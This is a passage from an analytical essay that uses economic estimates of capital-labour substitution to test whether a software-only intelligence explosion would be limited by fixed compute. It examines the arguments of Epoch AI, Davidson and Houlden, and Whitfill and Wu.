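| 0.4 | 7 months | 38 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 1,900 years |

The time to a tenfold gain varies by a factor of three, and the time to a 100,000-fold gain by a factor of a thousand. The starting pace matters less, because it changes all the times in the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of that pace as high as tenfold a year if every kind of software improvement is counted. At that rate, all the times would be a little under half as long.

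### Epoch AI's order of magnitude

Epoch AI wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would make any software-only singularity "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency", but it did not show the calculation. In the Forethought note, Davidson says he isn't sure where the figure comes from, and he reconstructs the argument from the maximum speed of 6.

At a maximum speed of 6, which corresponds to roughly the same elasticity, software in the example becomes ten times as efficient in seven months and 100 times as efficient in two years. This contradicts any claim that software would stop improving before it reached a tenfold gain.

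But Epoch AI was discussing a singularity, so it may have meant that progress would stop *accelerating* before a tenfold gain. This claim holds up much better. Testing it requires the return to research effort, r = λ/(1 − φ), which Eth and Davidson estimated. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. When φ is below 1, the condition φ + λ · ε > 1 is the same as ε > 1/r, so progress accelerates only while labour's share of research effort, ε, is larger than 1/r.

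Suppose AI labour starts at the level of today's human labour and grows in proportion to A, with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. Labour's share is 1/(1 + L^0.4). This share starts at one half and falls as L grows, so progress accelerates until L reaches (r − 1)^2.5.

If r is 2 or less, progress does not accelerate. At r = 2.5, acceleration stops once software has improved 2.8-fold, and r must be about 3.5 for acceleration to last through a tenfold improvement. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r, before they allowed for fixed hardware, was between 1 and 4, so Epoch AI's claim is right for most of that range.

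The acceleration is also slight. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.6, which gives an r of 2.5, the pace peaks at only 5 per cent above its starting level. The first tenfold gain takes two years, only slightly less than it would at the present trend.

That is much slower than the seven months in the earlier example, although the ceiling is the same. The difference comes from how much AI labour the company has on the first day. In the later Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. At ρ = −0.4, research immediately becomes 4.8 times as fast, then slows. So Epoch AI can be right that the loop would fizzle almost immediately, even if full automation leads to several years' worth of software progress in one year.

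### Davidson's threshold

Davidson's definition requires a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within one year. With hardware fixed, essentially all of that gain has to come from A. It would take 38 years at a maximum speed of 6 and 7 years at a maximum speed of 32, so neither speed meets the definition.

Solving the same formula for M gives the starting pace his definition requires. If 1 − φ is 0.4, software has to start at 225 times today's pace to improve 100,000-fold in a year. With α = 0.5 and no duplication of effort, reaching that pace requires a ρ closer to zero than about −0.13. The required pace falls to 41 times today's if 1 − φ is 0.2, and to 10.5 times if ideas do not get harder to find at all. These figures all assume unlimited labour from the beginning.

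Only part of Davidson's preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, meets the requirement. This fits reasonably well with his odds of 10 to 40 per cent, which he calls very tentative. He says these odds are significantly higher than a naive application of economic estimates would suggest, and the example supports this, since with ρ = −0.4 even φ = 1 would not be enough.

The later Forethought paper uses a less demanding standard. Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it will compress more than ten. They count progress from both compute and software, which together have recently raised effective compute about tenfold a year. Five orders of magnitude are therefore about five years of progress, which is between their two thresholds. A maximum speed of 32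 would fall just short of the three-year threshold, because it would give an 880-fold increase and three years of progress is a 1,000-fold increase.

The two sets of odds come from different assumptions about compute. The later paper sets σ to 1, so its simulations have no ceiling. In it, Davidson and Houlden represent compute bottlenecks through the initial speed-up, which ranges from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, and through a lower return to research.

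### Fixed compute without a ceiling

With σ = 1, unlimited labour would bring unlimited speed, but a fixed stock of chips still weakens the loop. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes longer than the one before by a factor of

2^((1 − φ) − λ(1 − α))

The doublings get faster only if λ(1 − α) is larger than 1 − φ, or equivalently if r · (1 − α) is above 1. The return to research, r, is multiplied by labour's share of research effort, 1 − α, because software progress can increase the labour but not the chips. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, the return falls by two thirds.

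This correction can reverse the conclusion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a policy paper by researchers from universities and several AI companies. It uses estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottlenecks emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

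Ho and Whitfill also calculated the effect of a Cobb-Douglas compute bottleneck and reached the opposite result. Their method relies on past progress having been steady. If software and research effort both grow at constant rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. For the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, they measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling.

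They then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's accounts since late 2022. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, or 1.3 and 0.85 as continuous growth rates. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, which gives a weighted average growth rate of 1.15 for research effort. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, a continuous rate of about 1.1. Dividing software efficiency's growth rate by research effort's gives an r of 0.96.

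Multiplying r by labour's share of one third reduces the estimates from published papers to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the OpenAI estimate to 0.3. All are well below 1, so each doubling would take longer than the last. The loop would accelerate only if compute's share were below 17 per cent at r = 1.2, or below 47 per cent at r = 1.9.

The data behind these numbers are poor. The uncertainty ranges for r include values above and below 1 even before the correction. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that was later used in language models. OpenAI's accounts leave out research at universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including university research would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

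A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes doubling A only doubles research labour. Better software also makes the artificial researchers smarter, which may be worth more than the additional copies. Each doubling of efficiency would have to multiply effective labour by between 3 and 6 to bring the estimates from published papers back up to 1. Davidson and Houlden adjust their figures upwards for smarter AI and downwards for compute bottlenecks, and get a median return of 1.2. So people who agree that σ equals 1 can still disagree about whether the loop accelerates.

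An accelerating loop also need not be fast. With φ = 0.6, λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas condition is satisfied because 0.6 + 0.5 is above 1. If AI labour starts at the level of today's human labour, software goes to infinity after 9.1 years, but the first tenfold gain takes 1.9 years and a 100,000-fold gain takes 6.2 years. In the earlier example with a maximum speed of 32, which has no acceleration, the first tenfold gain took about six weeks.

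### When the number of chips grows

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, as the definition of a software intelligence explosion requires, but in practice the stock will probably grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

The ceiling on research effort is proportional to compute, K, so the ceiling on the pace of progress is proportional to K^λ. A company that keeps adding research chips therefore keeps raising its maximum pace.

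Now suppose that, in the earlier example, research compute triples every year, AI labour is again unlimited from the first day, and λ and 1 − φ are both 0.4. Then r equals 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. This value reproduces the present trend, in which research effort and software efficiency both grow about threefold a year.

At a maximum speed of 6, the first tenfold gain now takes 6 months instead of 7, which is too short a time for new chips to make much difference. But the time to a 100,000-fold gain falls from 38 years to 6.5, and at a maximum speed of 32 it falls from 7 years to 3.2. Neither case meets Davidson's threshold, but progress no longer fades after the initial burst.

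After the burst, software growth settles at r times the growth rate of research compute. In the example this is threefold a year, the same as today. As long as the elasticity is below 1, it doesn't affect this long-run rate, only how far ahead of the old trend software ends up. With a maximum speed of 6, that lead is about 88-fold, or four years of software progress at the present rate. With a maximum speed of 32, it is about 5,800-fold, or eight years.

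For progress to accelerate again, compute would have to grow faster. AI could cause this, because better AI brings in more revenue, which companies use to buy more chips. Epoch AI accepts that AI could speed up the supply of chips in this way, but only if companies deployed it widely in the semiconductor supply chain and probably in much of the economy.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for acceleration that includes these economic loops. It adds up the loop through research labour, the loop through chips for training and the loop through chips for research. If σ is below 1 and labour is already abundant, the loop through research labour contributes nothing. Leaving aside the effects of data, their condition then reduces to:

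s · (1 + r) > 1

Here s is the percentage by which revenue rises when effective training compute rises by 1%, and companies spend a constant fraction of revenue on chips. At r = 1, s must be above 0.5.

Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a very rough estimate of s. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, training compute four- to fivefold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. If the growth in effective compute caused all the growth in revenue, s is a little over 0.4. That is below the threshold, but too close to it to rule out acceleration.

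The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Revenue may be growing partly because customers are still learning to use existing models, in which case s is lower. Companies also finance most of their spending with outside investment, so their stock of chips can grow faster than revenue alone would allow. Chip prices would rise if the whole industry bought more, even though one company can buy more without affecting them. Cunningham and colleagues mention further obstacles, including electric power and local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

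## Substitution estimates taken from the wider economy

Since the 1930s, economists have studied how easily machines and workers can replace each other. Epoch AI had no estimate for AI research, so it borrowed one from this literature, treating machines and buildings as equivalent to research compute and factory workers as equivalent to researchers.

The elasticity is hard to measure because wages and technology change together. If wages rise and factories install more machines per worker, the owners may be reacting to the wages, or the machines may have improved. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time cannot separate the two explanations. A researcher needs wages to differ for reasons unrelated to technology.

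### American factories and the figure of 0.7

Epoch AI's figure comes from a working paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval 2014), which put the elasticity for American manufacturing at about 0.7 and found that it had been stable since 1970. The final version, published under the same title in *Econometrica* (Oberfield and Raval 2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and finds a slight decline.

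Their method is to compare factories in different parts of the country in the same year. They assume that machines cost the same everywhere, while wages differ between commuting zones (groups of counties whose residents work in the same area). The Census of Manufactures covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. For each plant, Oberfield and Raval relate the ratio of capital costs to labour costs to the local wage, which they adjust for workers' education, experience and demographics:

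log(capital costs / labour costs) = (σ − 1) · log(local wage) + controls

Suppose wages in one area are 10 per cent higher than in another. If σ is 0.5, plants there use about 5 per cent more capital per worker. But they also pay each worker 10 per cent more, so their ratio of capital spending to labour spending is about 5 per cent lower. If σ were 1, the ratio would be the same in both areas. The ratios in the census imply a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants.

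High-wage areas might also have unusual technology, or workers who are more skilled than the data show, and either would push the estimate towards 1. To check, Oberfield and Raval repeat the estimation using only wage differences they can trace to causes outside manufacturing, such as the growth of other local industries or a pleasant climate, which makes people accept lower pay. The results stay between about 0.3 and 0.6.

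The figure for the whole sector is higher because customers also respond. When wages rise, plants that rely mostly on machines gain a cost advantage and take business from the others. Manufacturing as a whole then uses more capital per worker, even if no single plant has changed its methods. In simplified form:

σ(industry) = (1 − χ) · σ(plant) + χ · η

Here χ measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their costs, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (some use only capital and the rest only labour). η measures how strongly business shifts between plants when their costs change. For 1987 the average values are roughly 0.43 for σ(plant), 0.1 for χ and 2.9 for η, which gives an industry elasticity of 0.68. A similar aggregation from industries to the whole sector raises the elasticity to 0.72.

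By 2007 the sector's elasticity had fallen to 0.54, partly because customers had become less sensitive to price. With α = 0.5, the 1987 figure gives a maximum speed of 5.9 times today's pace, and the 2007 figure gives 2.3 times. Oberfield and Raval also show that their method overstates the elasticity somewhat if plants can open and close. Allowing for this, they get a range that averages 0.35 to 0.65, which gives maximum speeds of 1.5 to 3.6 times today's pace. Epoch AI's way of reasoning therefore leads to a lower ceiling than Epoch AI's own figure implies.

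### Surveys and publication bias

Several large surveys provide a broader basis for a forecast than one study of one sector. Chirinko (2008), in *σ: The Long and Short of It*, judged that the weight of the evidence favoured an elasticity between 0.40 and 0.60. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and estimated a long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87.

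*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 if each study counts equally, which is close enough to 1 that many economists would use Cobb-Douglas. But Gechert and colleagues argue that publication bias inflates this average. A negative elasticity makes no sense in theory, so a researcher who gets one will probably try another specification. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks reasonable and gets published.

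Imprecise estimates would normally scatter evenly around the true value, but under this kind of selection only the high ones remain, so the least precise estimates are also the highest. Gechert and colleagues find this pattern, and when they estimate the result of a perfectly precise study, the average drops to about 0.5. Several other ways of correcting for the bias give between 0.43 and 0.55.

They then estimate what elasticity the literature would imply if every study followed their preferred methods, and get 0.3, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.60. The two preferences that matter most are comparing industries rather than countries and using data on the cost of capital as well as on wages. They admit that other economists would choose different methods, but even the top of the interval is well below 1.

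The table converts these values with the formula for the maximum speed, again with α = 0.5.

| Source | σ | ρ | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval, working paper | 0.7 | −0.43 | 5.0 |
| Oberfield and Raval, final version | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2 to 5.0 |
| Chirinko | 0.40 to 0.60 | −1.5 to −0.67 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.22 to −0.15 | 1.8 to 103 |
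| Gechert and colleagues, average with each study counted equally | 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| The same, with preferred methods | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |

Correcting for publication bias alone reduces the maximum speed from 512 to 2.

Some studies find higher values. Balistreri, McDaniel and Wong (2002) estimated elasticities for 28 industries covering the whole US economy and could not reject Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) in 20 of them. This is weaker evidence for σ = 1 than it sounds, because noisy data are often compatible with much lower values too. A few prominent studies have reported elasticities above 1, including a cross-country study by Karabarbounis and Neiman that estimates 1.25. Gechert and colleagues consider cross-country comparisons a source of upward bias.

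### Why long-run estimates are higher

A factory can't replace its workers with machines the week after a pay rise, because it has to order the machines and may wait until the old ones wear out. An economist who looks only at the first year or two will therefore see little substitution. Oberfield and Raval also follow individual plants over time and find an elasticity of 0.21 at first and 0.34 after full adjustment. In the data of Gechert and colleagues, explicitly short-run estimates are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. In *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, Chirinko and Mallick (2017) get 0.40 when they filter out temporary fluctuations. The estimate falls by 40 to 70 per cent as they add the fluctuations back in.

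In the Forethought note, Davidson argues against Epoch AI that most estimates cover short periods and that longer-run estimates tend to be higher. He concludes that forecasters should take values of ρ very close to zero as seriously as the published ones.

Davidson is right that the long-run correction should be upward, but most published estimates are already meant to be long-run figures. By Gechert and colleagues' count, 70 per cent are intended as long-run estimates without any special adjustment, and others are adjusted explicitly. Oberfield and Raval's 0.7 is also a long-run figure, because local wage differences are very persistent (the correlation between 1990 and 2000 is 0.93) and plants in high-wage areas have had many years to adapt. The range of ρ that Davidson had heard, −1.2 to −0.15, almost exactly matches Knoblach and colleagues' long-run range when converted to ρ. If that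 is where it came from, it already includes the upward correction he recommends.

### New techniques for a new mix of inputs

Over an even longer run, people invent new ways of producing things. Davidson takes this idea from a 2003 paper by Charles Jones, the economist behind the equation of idea production. In Davidson's summary of the paper, a sudden influx of labour is of little use at first because there isn't enough capital for the extra workers. Later, firms invent production processes that suit the new balance of inputs, and the bottleneck weakens.

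A toy example shows how this could produce Cobb-Douglas. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of compute, and each research technique combines it with a fixed amount of labour. The first technique needs 1 unit of labour and yields 1 unit of research, the second needs 4 and yields 2, and the tenth needs 100 and yields 10. While the laboratory uses a single technique, labour beyond the required amount adds no research. But if it can switch freely between techniques, research grows with the square root of labour and has no ceiling.

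All of this depends on the list of techniques. If it stopped at the tenth, research speed could never exceed 10. Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy of completely rigid producers can behave like Cobb-Douglas as a whole, but only if productivity is distributed among them in a particular way. Oberfield and Raval note that the result is sensitive to this assumption, so they measure the distribution instead. They also build a model in which higher wages lead people to invent labour-saving techniques. If the elasticity is below 1 with existing techniques, the long-run elasticity in this model lies between that value and 1. If new techniques raised the elasticity for AI research halfway to 1, from 0.7 to 0.85, research speed would still have a maximum, but it would rise from 5 to about 51.

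Davidson also argues for ρ = 0 because Cobb-Douglas describes long-run growth well. Under Cobb-Douglas, labour's share of income stays constant, and for much of the twentieth century it roughly did. But the share can also stay constant when σ is below 1, if technology makes labour more productive at just the rate that offsets rising wages. The share has also changed more recently, falling in American manufacturing from about 73 per cent of income in 1970 to 55 per cent in 2011.

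### Could AI researchers adjust in weeks?

Davidson's boldest suggestion is that millions of fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, whereas firms may take years or decades to develop new techniques. If so, we might never notice the short-run bottleneck.

But inventing a new way to do research is itself research, and if it needs experiments, it faces the same bottleneck it is supposed to remove. Suppose that human researchers would need ten years to develop the new techniques, and that this work has an elasticity of 0.7 and α = 0.5. Unlimited AI labour could speed it up at most fivefold, so it would still take two years. Finishing in two weeks would require a speedup of about 260 times, and therefore an elasticity of at least 0.89. So Davidson's conclusion follows only if this part of research is already very close to Cobb-Douglas.

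Substitution might be easier in AI research than in manufacturing. Much of the delay in manufacturing comes from putting up buildings and waiting for machines to wear out, not from inventing new techniques. An AI laboratory can switch its chips from one kind of experiment to another almost at once. Some new techniques also need a lot of thought and few experiments. AI researchers could, for example, rewrite inefficient code, reanalyse the results of old experiments, or work out better rules for stopping a failing experiment early.

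Other techniques need testing on a large scale. Running much smaller experiments is one of the main ways abundant labour might save compute, but researchers have to know that results from small models carry over to big ones, and they find that out by training some big ones. If that took 30 trial runs, each using a tenth of the laboratory's research compute for a month, the testing would take three months however many AI researchers the laboratory had. I think the adjustment would be much faster than in manufacturing, but the compute-heavy part would determine how long it took.

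### Switching between kinds of research

Davidson also argues that the CES formula treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input, when there may be several independent routes to better AI. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, improve the scaffolding around finished models, or use models to generate better training data. Each route has its own ρ, and a laboratory would favour the one that made the best use of abundant labour.

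Oberfield and Raval's formula can test how much this matters if research projects take the place of factories. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on projects where compute makes up 80 per cent of the cost, and half on projects where it makes up 20 per cent. This gives a χ of 0.36, far more variety than in manufacturing, where χ is below 0.2 in every industry. Suppose each project has an elasticity of 0.4, and results from one kind of project can replace results from the other about as easily as customers switch between factories (η = 2.9). The laboratory's overall elasticity is then 1.3, so compute and labour would look like substitutes even though they are strong complements within every project.

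Research speed has a maximum here because every project still needs some compute, although an elasticity of 1.3 would normally mean there is none. With unlimited labour, and with compute moved to wherever it helps most, research could go 5.1 times as fast as today. If all projects used the same mix of compute and labour, the maximum would be 1.6 times. Having several routes therefore raises the maximum considerably, but removes it only if at least one route needs practically no compute and can sustain progress by itself. If the two kinds of project complement each other instead, with an η of 0.5, the maximum is only 1.7 times, and better scaffolding would be of limited use without a better model.

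### Elasticities between tasks

Models of AI and economic growth also use elasticities, but these often don't measure how well researchers can do without experiments. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), for example, simulates how automation would affect the whole economy and lets users choose how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other. The baseline value of 0.61 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes how far progress on some research tasks can make up for neglecting others.

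An elasticity depends on what is being combined and at what level, so these values don't all measure the same thing, even though they fall in the same range. Even within manufacturing, the same data for the same year give an elasticity of 0.43 for a plant and 0.72 for the sector.

Complementarity also limits growth less when every input can grow. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Cobb-Douglas for labour and capital in one of its growth models, while Epoch AI, where both Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later relied on σ = 0.7. The difference matters less in the growth model because the economy can invest in both machines and digital workers, and if both double, output doubles at any elasticity. σ becomes decisive when one input is fixed, as research compute is in a software intelligence explosion.

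### From the factory to the laboratory

The best argument for using factory estimates is that economists find complementarity almost everywhere they look. Knoblach and colleagues find that most industries do not differ significantly from the economy as a whole. Most of Oberfield and Raval's plant-level estimates for individual industries lie between 0.3 and 0.7, even though industries such as steel, food and electronics are very different. If AI research is one more industry, an elasticity of 1 or more would be surprising, and anyone who claims one should have a specific reason.

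Davidson gives specific reasons to think that researchers can substitute for compute more easily than factory workers can substitute for equipment. A washing machine manufacturer can't save on equipment by building smaller washing machines, but an AI researcher can often learn something useful from a smaller experiment. Experiments also provide information, which a good enough researcher can sometimes predict or get with less compute, whereas no amount of thinking can replace the physical work of a factory machine.

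The factory estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Oberfield and Raval adjust for differences in skill, which suits their purpose, but skill is what matters most about artificial researchers. The Forethought note cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. The median guess was six times as fast, which is above the maximum of five times that an elasticity of 0.7 allows even with unlimited labour. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they show how far the factory figure is from what some people in the field believe.

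The lower estimates make the conflict worse. Gechert and colleagues' preferred value of 0.3 would mean that an unlimited supply of researchers, however brilliant, could speed up AI progress by only about 35 per cent. Davidson finds any maximum speed-up below a factor of 10 implausible, and would presumably conclude that the estimates don't apply to AI research. A sceptic could reply that his intuition about unlimited researchers has never been tested, whereas the economic estimates at least come from data.

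The estimates are decent evidence for the compute objection's claim that compute and labour are complements in AI research, because capital and labour are complements in so many industries, but they are poor evidence of how much faster research could get before compute limits it. Knoblach and colleagues' range alone puts the maximum anywhere from 1.8 to 103 times today's pace, before adding any doubt about whether estimates from other industries apply to AI research.

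## Substitution estimates from AI companies

Evidence from AI research should be more informative than evidence from factories, and the simplest such evidence is the history of the field. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used this history to object to the CES calculations that Davidson had discussed. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude (a hundred-millionfold) in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the present boom in 2012. Research labour had grown by only three or perhaps four orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, labour would by now be a severe bottleneck, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Greenblatt thought this was clearly not happening.

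Under the CES formula, the ratio of compute spending to wages is proportional to (K/L)^ρ. On Greenblatt's figures, K/L grew between 10,000-fold and 100,000-fold. At ρ = −0.4, the ratio should have fallen to between 1 and 2.5 per cent of its earlier value, and even at ρ = −0.2, to between 10 and 16 per cent.

In 2024 OpenAI reportedly spent about $1.40 on research compute for every dollar of salaries. Extrapolating back from that ratio with ρ = −0.4 implies that AI researchers in 2012 spent between $57 and $143 on compute for every dollar of wages. That seems too high, given that AlexNet was trained that year on two graphics cards made for video games.

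The same history also makes the low ceilings harder to justify. If compute and labour each had a weight of one half in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, compute's share of research spending would be between 1 and 2.5 per cent today, and unlimited labour could speed up research by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000. A ρ of −0.4 gives a ceiling of 6 only if the two inputs happen to be in balance now, after compute has grown so much more than labour.

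Parker Whitfill replied to Greenblatt that the growth of the inputs proves little without their prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher even if the two were complements. He is right that quantities alone don't determine σ. If compute per researcher grew 10,000-fold, σ is 1 if compute became 10,000 times cheaper relative to labour, 0.7 if it became 500,000 times cheaper, and 1.3 if it became only 1,000 times cheaper.

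But the reply doesn't refute Greenblatt's point about budgets, because spending is price times quantity and already includes the fall in prices. Greenblatt gave no figures for past budgets, though, and his point assumes that α stayed the same. If researchers discovered methods that made better use of compute, companies would have spent more on it even with σ below 1. Davidson found Greenblatt's argument fairly compelling and took it as further reason to put ρ above −0.2, at least if K means raw compute. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

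### Four companies over eleven years

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how compute per employee responds to prices. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. These periods add up to 25 company-years, although the main results list 27 observations.

AI companies publish few of the necessary figures, so Whitfill and Wu's variables come from many places:

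| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, L | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business data provider | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up for each year | In a year without a major release, it equals the previous year's |
| Research compute, K | One third of training compute | OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024 holds for every company and year |
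| Wages, w | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and news reports | Salary is always 40 per cent of total pay |
| Price of compute, r | Epoch AI's data on chip rental prices, per unit of computation | Companies used the chips that were typical for the year |

They assume that AI systems did no research before 2025, so that labour means people. They also assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for whatever amount of research they want to do. The condition for lowest cost then gives an equation that they can fit to the data:

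ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

If wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute, a company should use σ per cent more compute per employee. Each company has its own constant, so the estimate depends on how each company changed over time, not on permanent differences between companies such as DeepMind and DeepSeek.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they also allow for their uncertainty about the data, the standard error roughly doubles to 0.66, but the estimate is still more than two standard errors above 1.

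An elasticity that high is hard to believe outside the range of the data. It corresponds to a ρ of 0.61, which with α = 0.5 implies that a company that lost all of its research compute would still make progress at about a third of its present pace, and few people who train models would agree with that.

Their second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The idea is that researchers need to test their methods at something close to the scale of the best current models, so experiments get more expensive as models grow. With T for training compute, the number of such experiments is proportional to K/T, and the equation becomes:

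ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T

This gives a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty about the data is included. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean perfect complements, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. With the larger standard error, the 95 per cent interval reaches up to 0.72, so the result is also compatible with the figure of 0.7 from American factories.

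### How the same data give opposite answers

The two versions differ on whether research became cheaper. Suppose that over a few years the price of compute halves and wages don't change. Meanwhile, a company doubles its staff, and both its research compute and its training runs grow 16-fold.

In response to a halving of the price of compute, the company increased its raw compute per employee eightfold, which implies a σ of 3. It now spends four times as much on compute per dollar of wages even though compute is cheaper, as a buyer does when two inputs are substitutes.

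A near-frontier experiment now needs 16 times as much compute, and compute is half the price, so each experiment costs eight times as much. The company can run the same number of experiments as before, which is half as many per employee. Since an eightfold price rise has only halved experiments per employee, σ is one third. The company spends more on experiments as they become more expensive because it can't easily do without them.

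According to Whitfill and Wu, compute became much cheaper relative to wages at AI companies, the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and labour's share of spending fell. This fall makes compute and labour look like substitutes if the estimate uses the price of compute, but like complements if it uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment.

### The missing data on experiments

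In both versions, Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is one third of training compute every year. The estimated number of near-frontier experiments therefore stays constant for each company, even if the actual number changed. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

The problem is worse than an inaccurate variable. Replace K with T/3 in the second equation, and ln T appears on both sides. Moving it all to one side leaves:

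ln L = constant − σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln T

Research compute has dropped out, so the estimate of −0.10 comes entirely from how headcount varied with prices after accounting for training compute. Among companies training models of a given size, the number of employees was only weakly related to the relative price of labour and compute. That might be because experiments and researchers are perfect complements, or because companies hired as many people as investors would pay for. The second version's R² of 0.98 looks excellent, but much of the fit is automatic because the same variable is on both sides of the equation.

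If the model is right, the coefficient on training compute in the rearranged equation should give the same σ as the coefficient on prices. Whitfill and Wu's tables don't report the training-compute coefficient, but growth rates give a rough idea of the σ the model would need. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, and that training compute across the industry grew four- to fivefold a year. If we assume for illustration that compute also became 1.4 times cheaper each year relative to wages, σ would have to be between about 0.5 and 1.05. At the lower end, the maximum speed is about twice today's pace, and at the upper end there is no maximum. So even if near-frontier experiments are the right input, these data don't show that they are perfect complements to labour.

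The first version has a related weakness. K is a fixed fraction of training compute, so it measures how quickly companies scaled up their training runs as chips got cheaper. Companies did this partly because they found that larger models worked better and because investors gave them more money. Any quantity that rose steadily over these years would correlate with the falling price of compute.

### What counts as research compute

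The ratio of one to three between research and training compute spending comes from a report in *The Information*, a technology news outlet, about OpenAI's spending in 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, but this was an amortised cost, spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which would make the actual research spending in 2024 $2 billion and the ratio two to three.

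*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from Epoch AI, estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million. This was 9.6 per cent of the company's $5 billion in research and development compute spending, a total that combines research and training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. The other 90 per cent went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

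By this count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs. By OpenAI's own categories, it spent a third as much on research as on training. The two ratios differ by a factor of almost 30, mostly because OpenAI's "training" category probably includes a lot of experimentation.

Whitfill and Wu mix the two definitions. They take the ratio of one to three from OpenAI's broad categories, but apply it to training compute from Epoch AI's database, which covers only the training of particular models. A critic of the study calculated that this puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company reported at least $1 billion for 2024 alone.

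Whitfill replied that such an error need not affect σ. If true research compute is always 30 times the estimate, the factor of 30 changes only the constant. The error affects σ only if it varies with relative prices. He added that the discrepancy should still make people less certain of the results, because there is clearly a lot about the companies' spending that outsiders don't understand.

If compute became four times cheaper relative to wages while a company went from spending three dollars on experiments per dollar of final training to spending nine, the first version would underestimate σ by about 0.8. If the ratio instead fell from nine to three, the first version would overestimate σ by the same amount, and correcting for this would lower the estimate from 2.58 to about 1.8. This is still well above 1, so the first result holds even with a fairly large error of this kind. The same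 is not true of the second version, because its estimate depends on data about how the ratio changes.

Data on this ratio remain scarce. Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. Final training runs made up 22.6 per cent of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The estimates are rough, and they measure spending rather than computation, which matters because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. They also cover only one period for each company, whereas estimating σ from experiments would require knowing how the ratio changed over several years.

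### Prices, pay and staff

Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis in several ways, and describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case.

| Version of the analysis | Observations | σ, raw compute (standard error) | σ, near-frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
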